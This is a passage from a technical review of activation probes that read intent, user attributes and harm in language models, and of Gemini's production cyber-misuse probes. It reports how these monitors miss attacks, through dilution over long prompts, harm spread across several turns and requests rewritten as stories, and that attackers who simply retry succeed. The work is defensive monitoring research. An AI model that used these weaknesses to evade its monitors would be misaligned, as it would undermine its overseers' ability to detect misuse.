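where *h* is the activation, *v* is the direction and *m* is the required cosine. The loss is 0 once the reading reaches *m*. On harmless inputs, the method instead penalises any positive reading. Across four jailbreaks, HARC reduced the average success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B.

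This suggests that strengthening the link helps, but the same training taught the models to write refusals to harmful requests, which could account for part of the improvement. The method recalculates its directions during training because they become outdated as the model changes. It doesn't recalculate them for each turn of a conversation, so it could still work less well if a direction rotates with the conversation history.

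None of these experiments tested a deployed defence, where a monitor must avoid flagging a large number of harmless conversations. Detecting attacks generated by language models may be weak evidence that a monitor can do this. When Kulkarni trained probes only on synthetic conversations, the probes detected most synthetic attacks but also flagged 99.1% of harmless examples from real chatbot users.

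## What a model represents about the user and other speakers

Researchers know less about how models represent a user's intent than about how they represent truth or harm. Harm probes can separate multi-turn attacks from harmless conversations, but they don't identify what the user wants. Other studies approach intent indirectly, by testing how a model represents who the user is, which of the user's preferences is current, or how each speaker feels. Some of these studies measure activations and others check only the model's answers. Activations and answers can disagree, as they did in Jayabahu's game.

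### User attributes and the words that reveal them

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. They took the probes' high accuracy as evidence that Llama-2-Chat builds an internal model of its user. The conversations were synthetic, with GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat playing users with a given attribute. They applied "reading" probes after an added prompt about the user, and "control" probes, used for steering, at the end of the user's message.

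A classifier that never sees the activations does almost as well. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained one on the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of characters in the same conversations. These are the accuracies:

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording of whole conversation | Wording of user's turns | Always guessing the commonest class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
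| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.33 |

Garg calls the wording classifier's accuracy the floor, and measures how much of the remaining room a probe fills:

(probe accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

For gender, the ratio is about a quarter (0.02/0.08, using rounded figures), and for education it is negative. Because there is so little room above the floor, a difference of one or two points changes the ratio a lot, so Garg relies on the raw comparison. The scores of all four reading probes fall within the wording classifier's 95% confidence interval.

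This weakens the argument that high accuracy shows Llama has an internal model of the user, but it doesn't show that Llama lacks one. The role-players wrote their messages to reveal the attribute, so a program that only counts words would score close to 1, as would a model with a detailed picture of the user.

Steering provides separate evidence that a direction represents more than the user's vocabulary, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that only recorded vocabulary would change the model's replies. However, adding a "child" direction might make the replies more childish even if the direction doesn't normally represent the user's age.

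The evidence for truth directions holds up better under the same analysis. Garg trained a classifier on the wording of number comparisons and tested it on Spanish translations. Its accuracy was 0.49, because the words that go with true number comparisons don't help with the translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes reached 0.97.

User attributes have had no equally demanding test. Garg trained a wording classifier on the GPT-3.5 conversations and tested it on the Llama-2-Chat ones. Its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, so it had partly learned the style of the model playing the user. There are no matching scores for the activation probes, but if their accuracy stayed near 0.95 on this split, the case for a user model would be much stronger. It would also help to test the probes on conversations that reveal the attribute only to someone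 with background knowledge. For example, a user who remembers watching the first Moon landing live must be fairly old, but a classifier that counts words could only make this connection if its training data contained similar examples.

### A different user takes over

If a model represents its user, that representation should change when someone else starts typing. The forum post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tests this using the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. The experiment used 600 conversations generated by GPT-3.5, each labeled with the user's age group (child, adolescent, adult or older adult), and added the words "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each. Logistic-regression probes then learned to predict the age group from the activation at the last token.

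Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test conversations, each with five user messages and five replies. The first two user messages fit one age group and the last three fit another. There are two sets of 48 conversations, each with four conversations for each of the 12 possible changes of age group. In the first set, the user announces the change, as when a child says that his mother is taking over the computer. In the second, the new user begins without any announcement. For example, a child asks for a story about a brontosaurus that learns to fly, and the next user asks for a memo about project deadlines.

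The author added the conversation to the model's context one turn at a time and counted the turns until the probe at layer 20 of 28 predicted the new age group. After an announcement of the new user, the probe did so almost immediately. Without one, it took zero to two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group.

The wording problem probably applies here too. When the user changes, the vocabulary changes at once, and so does the style of the assistant's replies, which are part of each added turn. A classifier that only counts words might therefore switch just as fast, but the author didn't test one.

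The probe recognised new adolescent users immediately, even when the change of user was unannounced, but this may reflect a bias in the probe more than the model's representation of the user. A conversation that mixes childish and adult language could look adolescent overall. In one unannounced change from a child to an adult, the probe still favoured "adolescent" after the adult's second message. Since the count stops at the first correct prediction, a probe that tends to predict "adolescent" in mixed conversations would seem especially quick to detect adolescents.

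Llama's own answers were much less accurate than the probe. When asked to choose the user's age group, it usually said "child", whoever the user was. Its answers improved when the author steered its activations towards the correct group, which the author interprets as unlocking knowledge the model already had. But the steering direction supplies the correct answer, so Llama's answers could have improved even if it had inferred nothing about the user.

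### Outdated preferences

A user can also change their mind during a conversation. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote dialogues in which a user revises preferences about meals, music or ways of learning, then asked models for the user's current preference. A typical mistake is to answer "gluten-free" after the user has switched to Mediterranean food.

The behavioural results show that the number of revisions causes this error more than prompt length does. In a simpler task that repeatedly assigns new values to a variable, Qwen2.5-7B answered almost perfectly when there were no reassignments, even when the prompts were just as long. In 331 of its 333 mistakes, it returned an old value of the right variable.

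For the activation experiment, the researchers trained a linear probe on the preference dialogues. It reads the final-layer activation *h* at the position where the answer begins, and gives each of 21 candidate values *v* the probability

*q*(*v*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)ᵥ,

where the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. They always tested the probe on dialogues outside its training set. When the model answered with an old preference, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. After the researchers shuffled the training labels, these probabilities were only 3.2% to 6.4%.

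The model's next word is also computed by a linear operation on this final activation, apart from a rescaling step. The probe and the output layer therefore process the same activation in a similar way, but their results favour different preferences. The current preference was slightly harder to read on errors than on correct answers (about 7% lower after adjusting for prompt length), but this difference is too small to explain the wrong answers.

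Guo and colleagues trace the errors to attention. At the answer position, they measured

ρ = *A*_old / (*A*_old + *A*_current),

where *A*_old is the attention on all the old values together and *A*_current is the attention on the current one. In Qwen, ρ was 19.4 percentage points higher on errors than on correct answers. A simple case shows why repeated revisions would have this effect. If the current value and *k* old values all get the same attention score, the current value receives only 1/(*k* + 1) of their combined attention. That is half with one old value and a tenth with nine, although nothing has happened to the current value itself.

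To test this explanation, the researchers raised the attention scores at the current value and lowered them at the old ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 88.6%, and every answer that had been correct stayed correct. The method isn't a general fix because it needs a parser that already identifies the current preference, but the result is good evidence that the errors come from selecting the wrong value. When the model makes this error, a monitor using the researchers' probe would correctly report the user's latest preference just before the model acted on an older one.

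Newer models make similar errors when the history is complicated enough. With logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct current state in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18. Both were right in all 40 cases when the prompt stated the final situation directly. The researchers could read activations only in open models, so it is unknown whether the right answer was still readable in the activations of these two models.

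### Changed intent and longer conversations

A user's intent includes both the task and its details. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, studied changes in both by examining only the models' answers. They started from single-turn problems with known solutions and worked backwards to invent earlier turns. In these turns, the user may hold back a detail until later, give a wrong detail and then correct it, or first request a different but related task. By the last message, the user wants exactly what the original problem required, so the researchers can still grade the answer against the original solution.

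GPT-5.5 solved 99.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original form, but only 80.5% after six such changes. Since the conversations with changes were also longer, the researchers compared conversations of equal length, using GPT-5.1 on the same kind of problem:

| Conversation | Turns | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original problem | 1 | 98.0% |
| One late detail, one correction, one new task | 4 | 87.0% |
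| The same changes, plus three repeated messages | 7 | 87.5% |
| Two late details, two corrections, two new tasks | 7 | 82.0% |

Adding three turns that only repeated earlier messages did not affect accuracy, whereas adding three more changes of intent lowered it. Tack and colleagues conclude that changes of intent cause most of the drop in accuracy and that length alone has little effect.

The conclusion is plausible, but this comparison is small. The two seven-turn conversations differ by 11 answers on 200 problems, or about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of answers were independent. The repeated messages may also have helped the model by restating what the user wanted, which would hide some of the harm from length. In another experiment, GPT-5.5 wrote database queries after the task had changed twice. Restating the user's full current request at every turn raised its accuracy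 from 65% to 75%. Results from four models also support the conclusion, because their accuracy on mathematics kept falling as the researchers added more changes of the same type, whichever type it was.

Changes of task caused most of the difficulty. GPT-5.1 solved about 97% of the mathematics problems when the user added two late details or made two corrections, but 87% when the user changed the task twice. The researchers also asked it to state the user's current intent after each turn. A judge model accepted 96% of its statements in conversations with two corrections and 82% in those with two changes of task.

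So the model sometimes fails to work out what the user now wants, and it can also fail after being told. GPT-5.5 solved 80% of database queries in a single turn but fewer over several turns, even when the full request was restated at every turn. Some failures have little to do with intent. On software problems, GPT-5.1's score fell from 72% to 0%, largely because it used up its allowed tool calls.

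No study has yet examined a model's activations when the task changes. The new task might be readable from the activations while the old one still controls the answer, as with outdated preferences, or the model might never form a clear representation of the new task. Researchers can't tell which from the answers alone.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

In a conversation, a concept such as anger may apply to only one participant. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied this in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They note that a representation of an emotion doesn't imply that the model feels it.

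The researchers had the model write short stories about characters with each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. The resulting directions seem to follow whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text. Readings along these directions at the colon just before the assistant's reply predicted the emotions in the reply with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

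To separate the speakers, the researchers used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which they had chosen each speaker's emotion at random. An excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant, for example. They then found directions for each speaker's emotion, once from the human's turns and once from the assistant's. This gives four directions per emotion:

| Where the activations come from | Human's emotion | Assistant's emotion |
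| --- | --- | --- |
| Human's turns | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| Assistant's turns | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two present-speaker directions were very similar, as were the two other-speaker directions, but the present-speaker directions were nearly perpendicular to the other-speaker ones. Claude therefore seems to use one direction for "the current speaker is angry" and another for "the other speaker is angry", with the human and the assistant switching roles at every turn. The researchers found no direction that stayed tied to the human or the assistant throughout the conversation.

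The directions hardly changed when the speakers were renamed "Person 1" and "Person 2", or when the dialogue was presented as a story told by the assistant, so they aren't specific to the roles in a chat. This fits the two-sided argument in Gemma 3, where the factuality reading switched when the speaker changed.

The directions for the present speaker's emotions and the other speaker's are nearly perpendicular, which is good evidence that the model has two representations. But plain cosine similarity poorly predicts how well a probe transfers between them, so a probe for one speaker's anger may still respond to the other's. The other-speaker directions also seem to include some of the present speaker's likely reaction, so the two representations probably overlap in content.

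The researchers also looked for a direction that would track a character's emotion at every token, even when the emotion wasn't relevant to the words. A probe trained on several kinds of dialogue, including some with hidden emotions, identified the right one of 15 emotions in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the kind of dialogue. But the ordinary texts that scored highest on the probe had little recognisable emotional content, so the probe had probably learned quirks of its training data. A model may not need a constant record of the user's sadness, because attention can retrieve it from earlier messages. The model may therefore still have the information when a probe's reading disappears for a few turns.

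### Slots for described characters

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar arrangement for character traits in Qwen3-32B. Each prompt describes eight characters in turn, using four sentences per character to imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or bravery. The researchers recorded the activation at the full stop of each sentence and tried to read from it the traits of all the characters described so far.

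An ordinary linear probe would have to use the same direction for a trait wherever it appears. Their probe instead has several linear classifiers, called slots, and learns which ones to use for each character at each point. For an activation *h*, it predicts a character's trait from

softmax(Σₖ αₖ*W*ₖᵀ*h*),

where *W*ₖ contains the weights of slot *k*, and αₖ is the share that this slot gets in the prediction. The shares also depend on *h* and on which character the prediction is about. With one slot, the probe identified 29.7% of the traits, and with two it identified 47.0%. One slot specialised in the character under description and another in the character before. Their weights were almost uncorrelated (*r* = 0.11), so while Qwen reads about Bob, it also represents what it read about Alice, but in a different direction.

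The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Traits from the user's turns remained readable somewhat longer, but neither role had its own slot. In another version, the assistant and the user described themselves in separate turns. These self-descriptions produced almost the same readings as descriptions of invented characters. The researchers also saw no special treatment of self-descriptions in two other large models.

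Two methods, applied to different models and concepts, therefore suggest that models represent people by their position in the text rather than by a fixed identity. This is consistent with Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that the assistant axis describes the user during the user's messages.

However, self-description is a weak test of whether the assistant has a special representation of itself. The user proposes a game of describing "a hypothetical third party character or ourselves", and the assistant's turn then describes the assistant as, for example, waking at dawn. There is little reason to expect Qwen to represent this as information about itself. The model might still have a special representation for things it consistently says about itself, such as that it is a language model.

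Bogdan and Lindsey also tested which slot the model uses. They replaced the activations on a character's tokens with those from a prompt in which the character had a different trait. When they did this on Alice's own tokens, Qwen changed its answer about whether anyone in the list was tall. Replacing the activations on Bob's tokens, where a probe can also read Alice's trait, had virtually no effect on that answer. Qwen does use this second slot for other questions. Changing it made Qwen more likely to report that two neighbouring characters had opposite traits, and the information there also helped Qwen work out who came after Alice.

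### Detecting a concept without knowing whose it is

These results create a problem for monitors that look for a concept anywhere in a conversation. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each either 1 or 0. The first represents the current speaker's anger, and the second represents the other speaker's.

| Conversation | User's tokens | Assistant's tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angry user, calm assistant | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
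| Calm user, angry assistant | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

If both speakers write equally much, a probe on the first coordinate averages 0.5 in both conversations, so we can't tell from the average who is angry. From the turn-by-turn scores, the angry user would seem to calm down whenever the assistant starts to reply. The training data can make this worse. If both speakers have the same mood in every training dialogue, the difference of means is (1, 1), and the probe scores 1 on every token of both conversations.

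A monitor could track what the model represents about the user by reading the present-speaker direction on the user's tokens and the other-speaker direction on the assistant's. This is easy in a simple conversation, because the chat template shows where each turn begins, but much harder when one message contains several speakers, as in a pasted email thread or a story. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same two directions in a dialogue inside a story, where the present speaker may be a character rather than the person who sent the message.

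An emotion reading can also describe none of the speakers. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose in the prompt from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the probe's "terrified" reading rose on the user's words, although the user expressed only relief. The reading seems to reflect how dangerous the situation is. A monitor that used it to conclude that the user was frightened would be wrong, even though the probe had detected something important.

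None of these studies tested harmful intent, but probes for it could have the same problem. A message from someone planning a poisoning and one from a novelist writing about a poisoner both contain the concept of harmful intent, and a probe trained on direct requests may not distinguish them. Bogdan and Lindsey point out a related risk, that the usual way of naming a sparse autoencoder's features could mislabel one that describes the previous character.

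A monitor might be able to detect hidden sycophancy by checking whether the user's opinion is represented on the assistant's tokens while the assistant claims to reason independently. This would be weak evidence on its own, because if models routinely carry information about the previous speaker into the next turn, the user's opinion will often be represented there even when the assistant disagrees with it. To show sycophancy, a researcher would have to change that representation and see whether the assistant's answer changed with it.

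## Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini

Google runs misuse probes on public versions of Gemini, so the probes have to work on real requests of every length. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and their paper, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describes research that informed this deployment. Their biggest technical problem was handling long prompts. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed almost every attack in prompts of up to a million tokens, mainly because of how it combined the scores of individual tokens. Better ways of combining the scores fixed most of this, but the probes still missed many multi-turn attacks and attacks disguised as stories.

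### The task and the data

The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a prompt, and don't check its replies. Using a second language model to check every request could double serving costs, whereas a probe reuses activations Gemini has already computed. Cybersecurity is hard to monitor because a request to exploit a software flaw can look a lot like a request to fix one, and both resemble ordinary coding requests.

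Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on all of the following kinds of data, but used only some of them for training or for choosing the threshold:

| Data | In training | Used to choose the threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn attacks and harmless security conversations | Yes | No |
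| Long attacks and long ordinary coding requests | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | No | No |

The short ordinary requests included real user traffic with personal information removed. The training examples came from one Google product and the test examples from another. The long prompts and multi-turn conversations were synthetic. The researchers made long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short requests, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They put the harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The multi-turn attacks began with harmless or ambiguous questions and escalated, while the harmless conversations stayed on the topic of security but never became malicious. The training set contained 1,928 short attacks but only 41 multi-turn ones.

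The researchers left long prompts out of training because of the cost. If each activation has 5,000 two-byte numbers, the activations for a million-token prompt take up 10 gigabytes. A full training set of such prompts did not fit in their hardware's memory, and moving the data in and out made training 22 times as expensive. They therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

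### Five ways to combine token scores

A probe gives each token *j* a score *s*ⱼ, but the monitor needs one score for the whole prompt. Kramár and colleagues compared these ways of getting it:

| Method | Score for a prompt of *n* tokens |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σⱼ *s*ⱼ |
| Moving average | maxⱼ *e*ⱼ, where *e*ⱼ = ½*s*ⱼ + ½*e*ⱼ₋₁ and *e*₀ = 0 |
| Attention | Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ |
| MultiMax | maxⱼ *s*ⱼ |
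| Rolling attention | The highest value of Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*s*ⱼ / Σⱼ *a*ⱼ over any ten consecutive tokens |

The mean and the moving average use a linear probe. The other three methods first pass each activation through a small neural network, which outputs a vector *y*ⱼ. The score is then *v·y*ⱼ, and the attention weight is *a*ⱼ = exp(*q·y*ⱼ). The probe learns *v* and *q* in training, and *q* lets it give more weight to the tokens that matter. These probes have several heads, each with its own *v* and (for attention) its own *q*, and add up the heads' results.

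### How length dilutes a score

Suppose 10 consecutive tokens in a 10,000-token prompt are harmful and score 5 each, while the other 9,990 score 0. The mean score is 50/10,000 = 0.005, but the maximum is 5. The table shows the same harmful passage in prompts of different lengths. The attention column assumes that each harmful token has *e*⁵ ≈ 148 times the weight of a harmless one.

| Length of prompt | Mean | Attention | Moving average | Maximum |
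| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 0.5 | 4.71 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005 | 0.65 | 5.00 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 5.00 | 5 |

Attention solves the problem for short prompts but not for very long ones. A weight of 148 is large enough when there are 90 harmless tokens but not when there are nearly a million, and training on short prompts does not require a probe to learn a larger weight. Rolling attention gives 5 at every length because ten tokens are always enough to fill its window.

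Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix the problem with averaging, because harmless tokens don't all score exactly 0. If every token's score also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.01. The harmful passage raises the mean by only half a standard deviation, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the same passage raises the mean by five standard deviations, and the AUROC is almost 1. Dilution therefore makes the mean worse at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, which an offset shift doesn't do.

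Averaging over tokens can weaken a signal in texts of ordinary length too. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), taking the maximum instead detected a model's factual errors better in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, though by only about two points on average.

The maximum has the opposite weakness, because every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If a harmless token has a probability *p* of scoring above the threshold, and tokens are independent, then a harmless prompt of *n* tokens triggers an alarm with probability

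1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is one in a million, this is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens but 63% for a million. Real tokens aren't independent, so the actual increase is probably slower.

A rolling window reduces the effect of isolated errors. If one token scores 10 and the rest score 0, the maximum is 10 and the moving average is 5, but an equally weighted average over ten tokens is only 1. With a threshold of 4, the ten-token average would not flag this token but would still flag the harmful passage.

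### Error rates on short, long and multi-turn inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained 100 versions of each probe from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on validation data. They chose every threshold using short prompts and then kept it fixed. The results also include Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier and prompted to detect cyberattack requests, and a probe that AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, found after trying about 2,500 designs.

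| Method | False alarms: short | False alarms: long | False alarms: multi-turn | Missed attacks: short | Missed attacks: long | Missed attacks: multi-turn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 5.41% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
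| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.76% | 3.28% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 30.50% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 1.72% | 6.56% | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The long-prompt results closely follow the arithmetic. The mean and attention probes missed most long attacks, and the MultiMax probe caught nearly all of them but raised false alarms on 7.76% of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.3% of short ones. A version of MultiMax with 20 heads raised them on 82.14%. Rolling attention kept both errors low without any long training prompts, and the researchers selected it for further experiments. (The paper says elsewhere that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long inputs, but in these results their problem is missed attacks.)

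AlphaEvolve's probe also did well, but it is a weaker test of whether a probe can generalise from short prompts to long ones. AlphaEvolve's search used some long prompts to choose between designs, although the probe was not trained on them.

The false alarm rates on multi-turn conversations aren't comparable with those on short and long prompts, because the harmless multi-turn conversations are about security and were designed to resemble attacks. Short security questions are a fairer comparison. The rolling attention probe flagged 6.71% of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.09%. The multi-turn percentages imply that there were only 61 harmless conversations, so the probe's 11.48% rate means 7 false alarms.

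The method of combining a probe's token scores has to suit how the probe was trained. When the researchers trained a probe with attention but took the maximum score in testing, it flagged 43.97% of harmless long prompts. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar problem with directions fitted at the last token of a text. In all six cases, scoring every token with such a direction and taking the maximum gave a lower AUROC than scoring only the last token, by up to 0.10.

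Kramár and colleagues ranked the methods by a weighted average of their errors, which counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The rolling attention probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. The paper states a weight of 5 for missed attacks, but these figures match a weight of 2. A weight of 5 would give about 4.2% and 3.1%, so Flash would still have the lower error. The probe's advantage is that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model.

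### A weak total or a changed representation

A probe can miss an attack in a long input because harmless tokens dilute the score, or because the model represents the harmful passage differently in that context. A better way of combining token scores can fix dilution, since the harmful tokens still score highly, but it can't fix a changed representation. For example, suppose the probe reads the first coordinate of each activation, and harmful tokens have the activation (5, 0) in short prompts but (0, 5) in a conversation. The harmful tokens in the conversation then score 0, so taking the mean, the maximum or any weighted average of the scores won't detect them.

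Dilution explains most of the failure on long prompts. The best evidence is the comparison between the mean and the moving average. Both use a linear probe trained with the mean, and they differ mainly in how they combine its scores at test time. The moving average caught 98% of long attacks while flagging 14% of harmless long prompts, so the harmful tokens must still have stood out along a direction learned from much shorter inputs.

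The moving average caught 95% of multi-turn attacks but also flagged 75% of harmless security conversations, so it hardly separated the two. Rolling attention did much better, flagging 11% of the harmless conversations, but it missed 26% of the attacks. Even the probe trained on long prompts missed 29%.

This could be because the representations changed, since harmfulness directions from single prompts often fit conversations poorly. Another possible explanation is that attackers can spread the evidence over several messages, so that no passage looks very harmful by itself. For example, if four messages each raise the score to 1 and the threshold is 3, the maximum stays at 1 and the probe misses the attack, although the total is 4. The training set may also have had too few multi-turn attacks to learn from, with only 41. Finally, some conversations may be hard to judge, since Gemini 2.5 Flash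 flagged 20% of the harmless ones and missed 14% of the attacks.

Kramár and colleagues did not test which explanation is right. Comparing the scores of the same harmful tokens with and without the earlier conversation would help tell them apart, because a problem with aggregation would leave those scores unchanged.

### A probe trained on long sessions

Later work by the company Reflection AI shows how much long multi-turn training data can improve a probe. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 52,387 conversations with a median length of 18,600 tokens, mostly sessions of a model using tools as an agent. They divided each session into chunks, each containing a distinct request, action or explanation, and labelled over a million of these chunks instead of giving each session one label.

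Their probe is a small recurrent network that updates a summary of the conversation at every token. It can learn how much of the summary to keep, so in principle it can add up evidence from several messages and then drop it when the model refuses. An attention probe is less flexible, because a harmful passage with a large weight stays in its average through all the later text.

The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it would flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. These are the results on individual chunks in the test set:

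| Monitor | Harmful chunks detected | Harmless chunks flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% | 10.8% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K3 (a language model reading the text) | 72.7% | 7.2% |

The recurrent probe did better than the attention probe on both measures. Its lead over Kimi K3 is partly due to flagging more chunks of both kinds. The lead was much smaller for whole sessions, where the recurrent probe detected 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%. The probe's main strength is therefore finding where the harm occurs, which is useful if a developer wants to stop one harmful action without ending the whole session.

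The labels contributed a lot to this. In a separate comparison, Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of network with one label per session. It ranked whole sessions slightly better than a version trained on chunks but was much worse at locating harmful requests and replies.

Even with this training data, both probes and language models became less accurate as more text preceded a chunk. The researchers note that the content of the sessions also changed with length, so they can't attribute the decline to length alone. They also didn't compare a frozen direction with a refitted one at different lengths, which would help to distinguish the two kinds of failure.

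### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 requests is an attack. At its error rates on short prompts, the rolling-attention probe would catch about 91 of the 100 attacks in a million requests, but it would also flag about 7,000 ordinary requests.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂. A request passes if its score is at or below τ₁, and the system flags it if the score is at or above τ₂. Flash makes the decision for any score in between. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash by itself, although the confidence intervals were wide and often overlapped. (An appendix gives about 3% for the same setting.)

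The cascade can have a lower error than Flash alone because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. The probe is reliable at extreme scores, including on some requests that Flash gets wrong, so sending every request to Flash would increase both error and cost. Anthropic found in 2025 that probes work well as the first stage of such a system. By October 2026, OpenAI was using probes followed by a model-based reviewer to detect misbehaviour by its own models, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

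A cascade can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. An attack that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model, even if that model would have easily detected it. If length dilutes the score of a long attack to almost 0, the attack will probably pass. An attack would probably also pass if the monitored model represented harm along a direction that the probe doesn't read. So the probe still has to work well enough on long and multi-turn inputs to score attacks above τ₁.

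### Attacks outside the training data

The rolling-attention probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, which modify a harmful request in a standard way, such as adding a string of characters. The probe missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of these rewritten attacks. The researchers checked that each story still led to a harmful answer.

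*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested more systematically how well probes generalise to new attacks. It used 13 public datasets, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B.

Switching among mean, attention and MultiMax pooling, with nothing else changed, shifted AUROC by at most about three points on these datasets. The differences were much larger on Kramár and colleagues' long prompts, as expected if pooling matters mainly for long inputs.

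David and Fomin instead followed the user's message with a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, and had the probe read the activations at the end of that instruction. The system does this on a copy of the model's stored state, so the added text doesn't affect the reply. The method builds on *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), in which Tillman and Mossing found that a task instruction improves probes.

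The instruction raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Qwen, where the probe was already close to its ceiling. Asking the model to classify the input as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, worked about as well. The gain therefore seems to come from asking for a classification, not from mentioning malice. Most pooled probes improved too.

In Gemma, adding a classification instruction made the directions for different attacks much more alike. David and Fomin calculated a difference-of-means direction for each source of attacks, and the average cosine between these directions rose from 0.18 without the instruction to 0.90 with it. A direction calculated from the other sources then separated a new source's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.93, up from 0.74. This is relevant to the failure that aggregation can't fix, because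 it suggests that a developer can sometimes make differing representations of harm more alike when reading them. In Llama and Qwen, directions already transferred well without the instruction, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.96.

A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a practical threshold. On one dataset of prompt-injection attacks, the Gemma probe with the instruction had an AUROC of 0.916 but detected only 3.8% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. Across all nine malicious datasets, its detection rate averaged 42%, up from 18% without the instruction. In Llama, naming the real classes, "malicious" and "benign", raised the average detection rate at the same false-positive rate from 31% to 51%, while the labels "A" and "B" lowered it to about 23%.

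David and Fomin used only single-turn prompts, so nobody knows whether the instruction would also align the directions from different stages of a conversation. This would be fairly easy to test, and a positive result could help with multi-turn attacks. The rolling-attention probe for Gemini missed about a quarter of those attacks.

Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the monitor. They tried giving an attacking model feedback on its failures over ten rounds, but this worked no better than making the same number of independent first attempts. This means that an attacker can make progress just by trying again.

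Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model and found that the recurrent probe reduced the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacking system had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not learn what the probe misses. Even so, at least one successful attack went undetected for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested.

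## Monitoring agents by accumulating changes across turns

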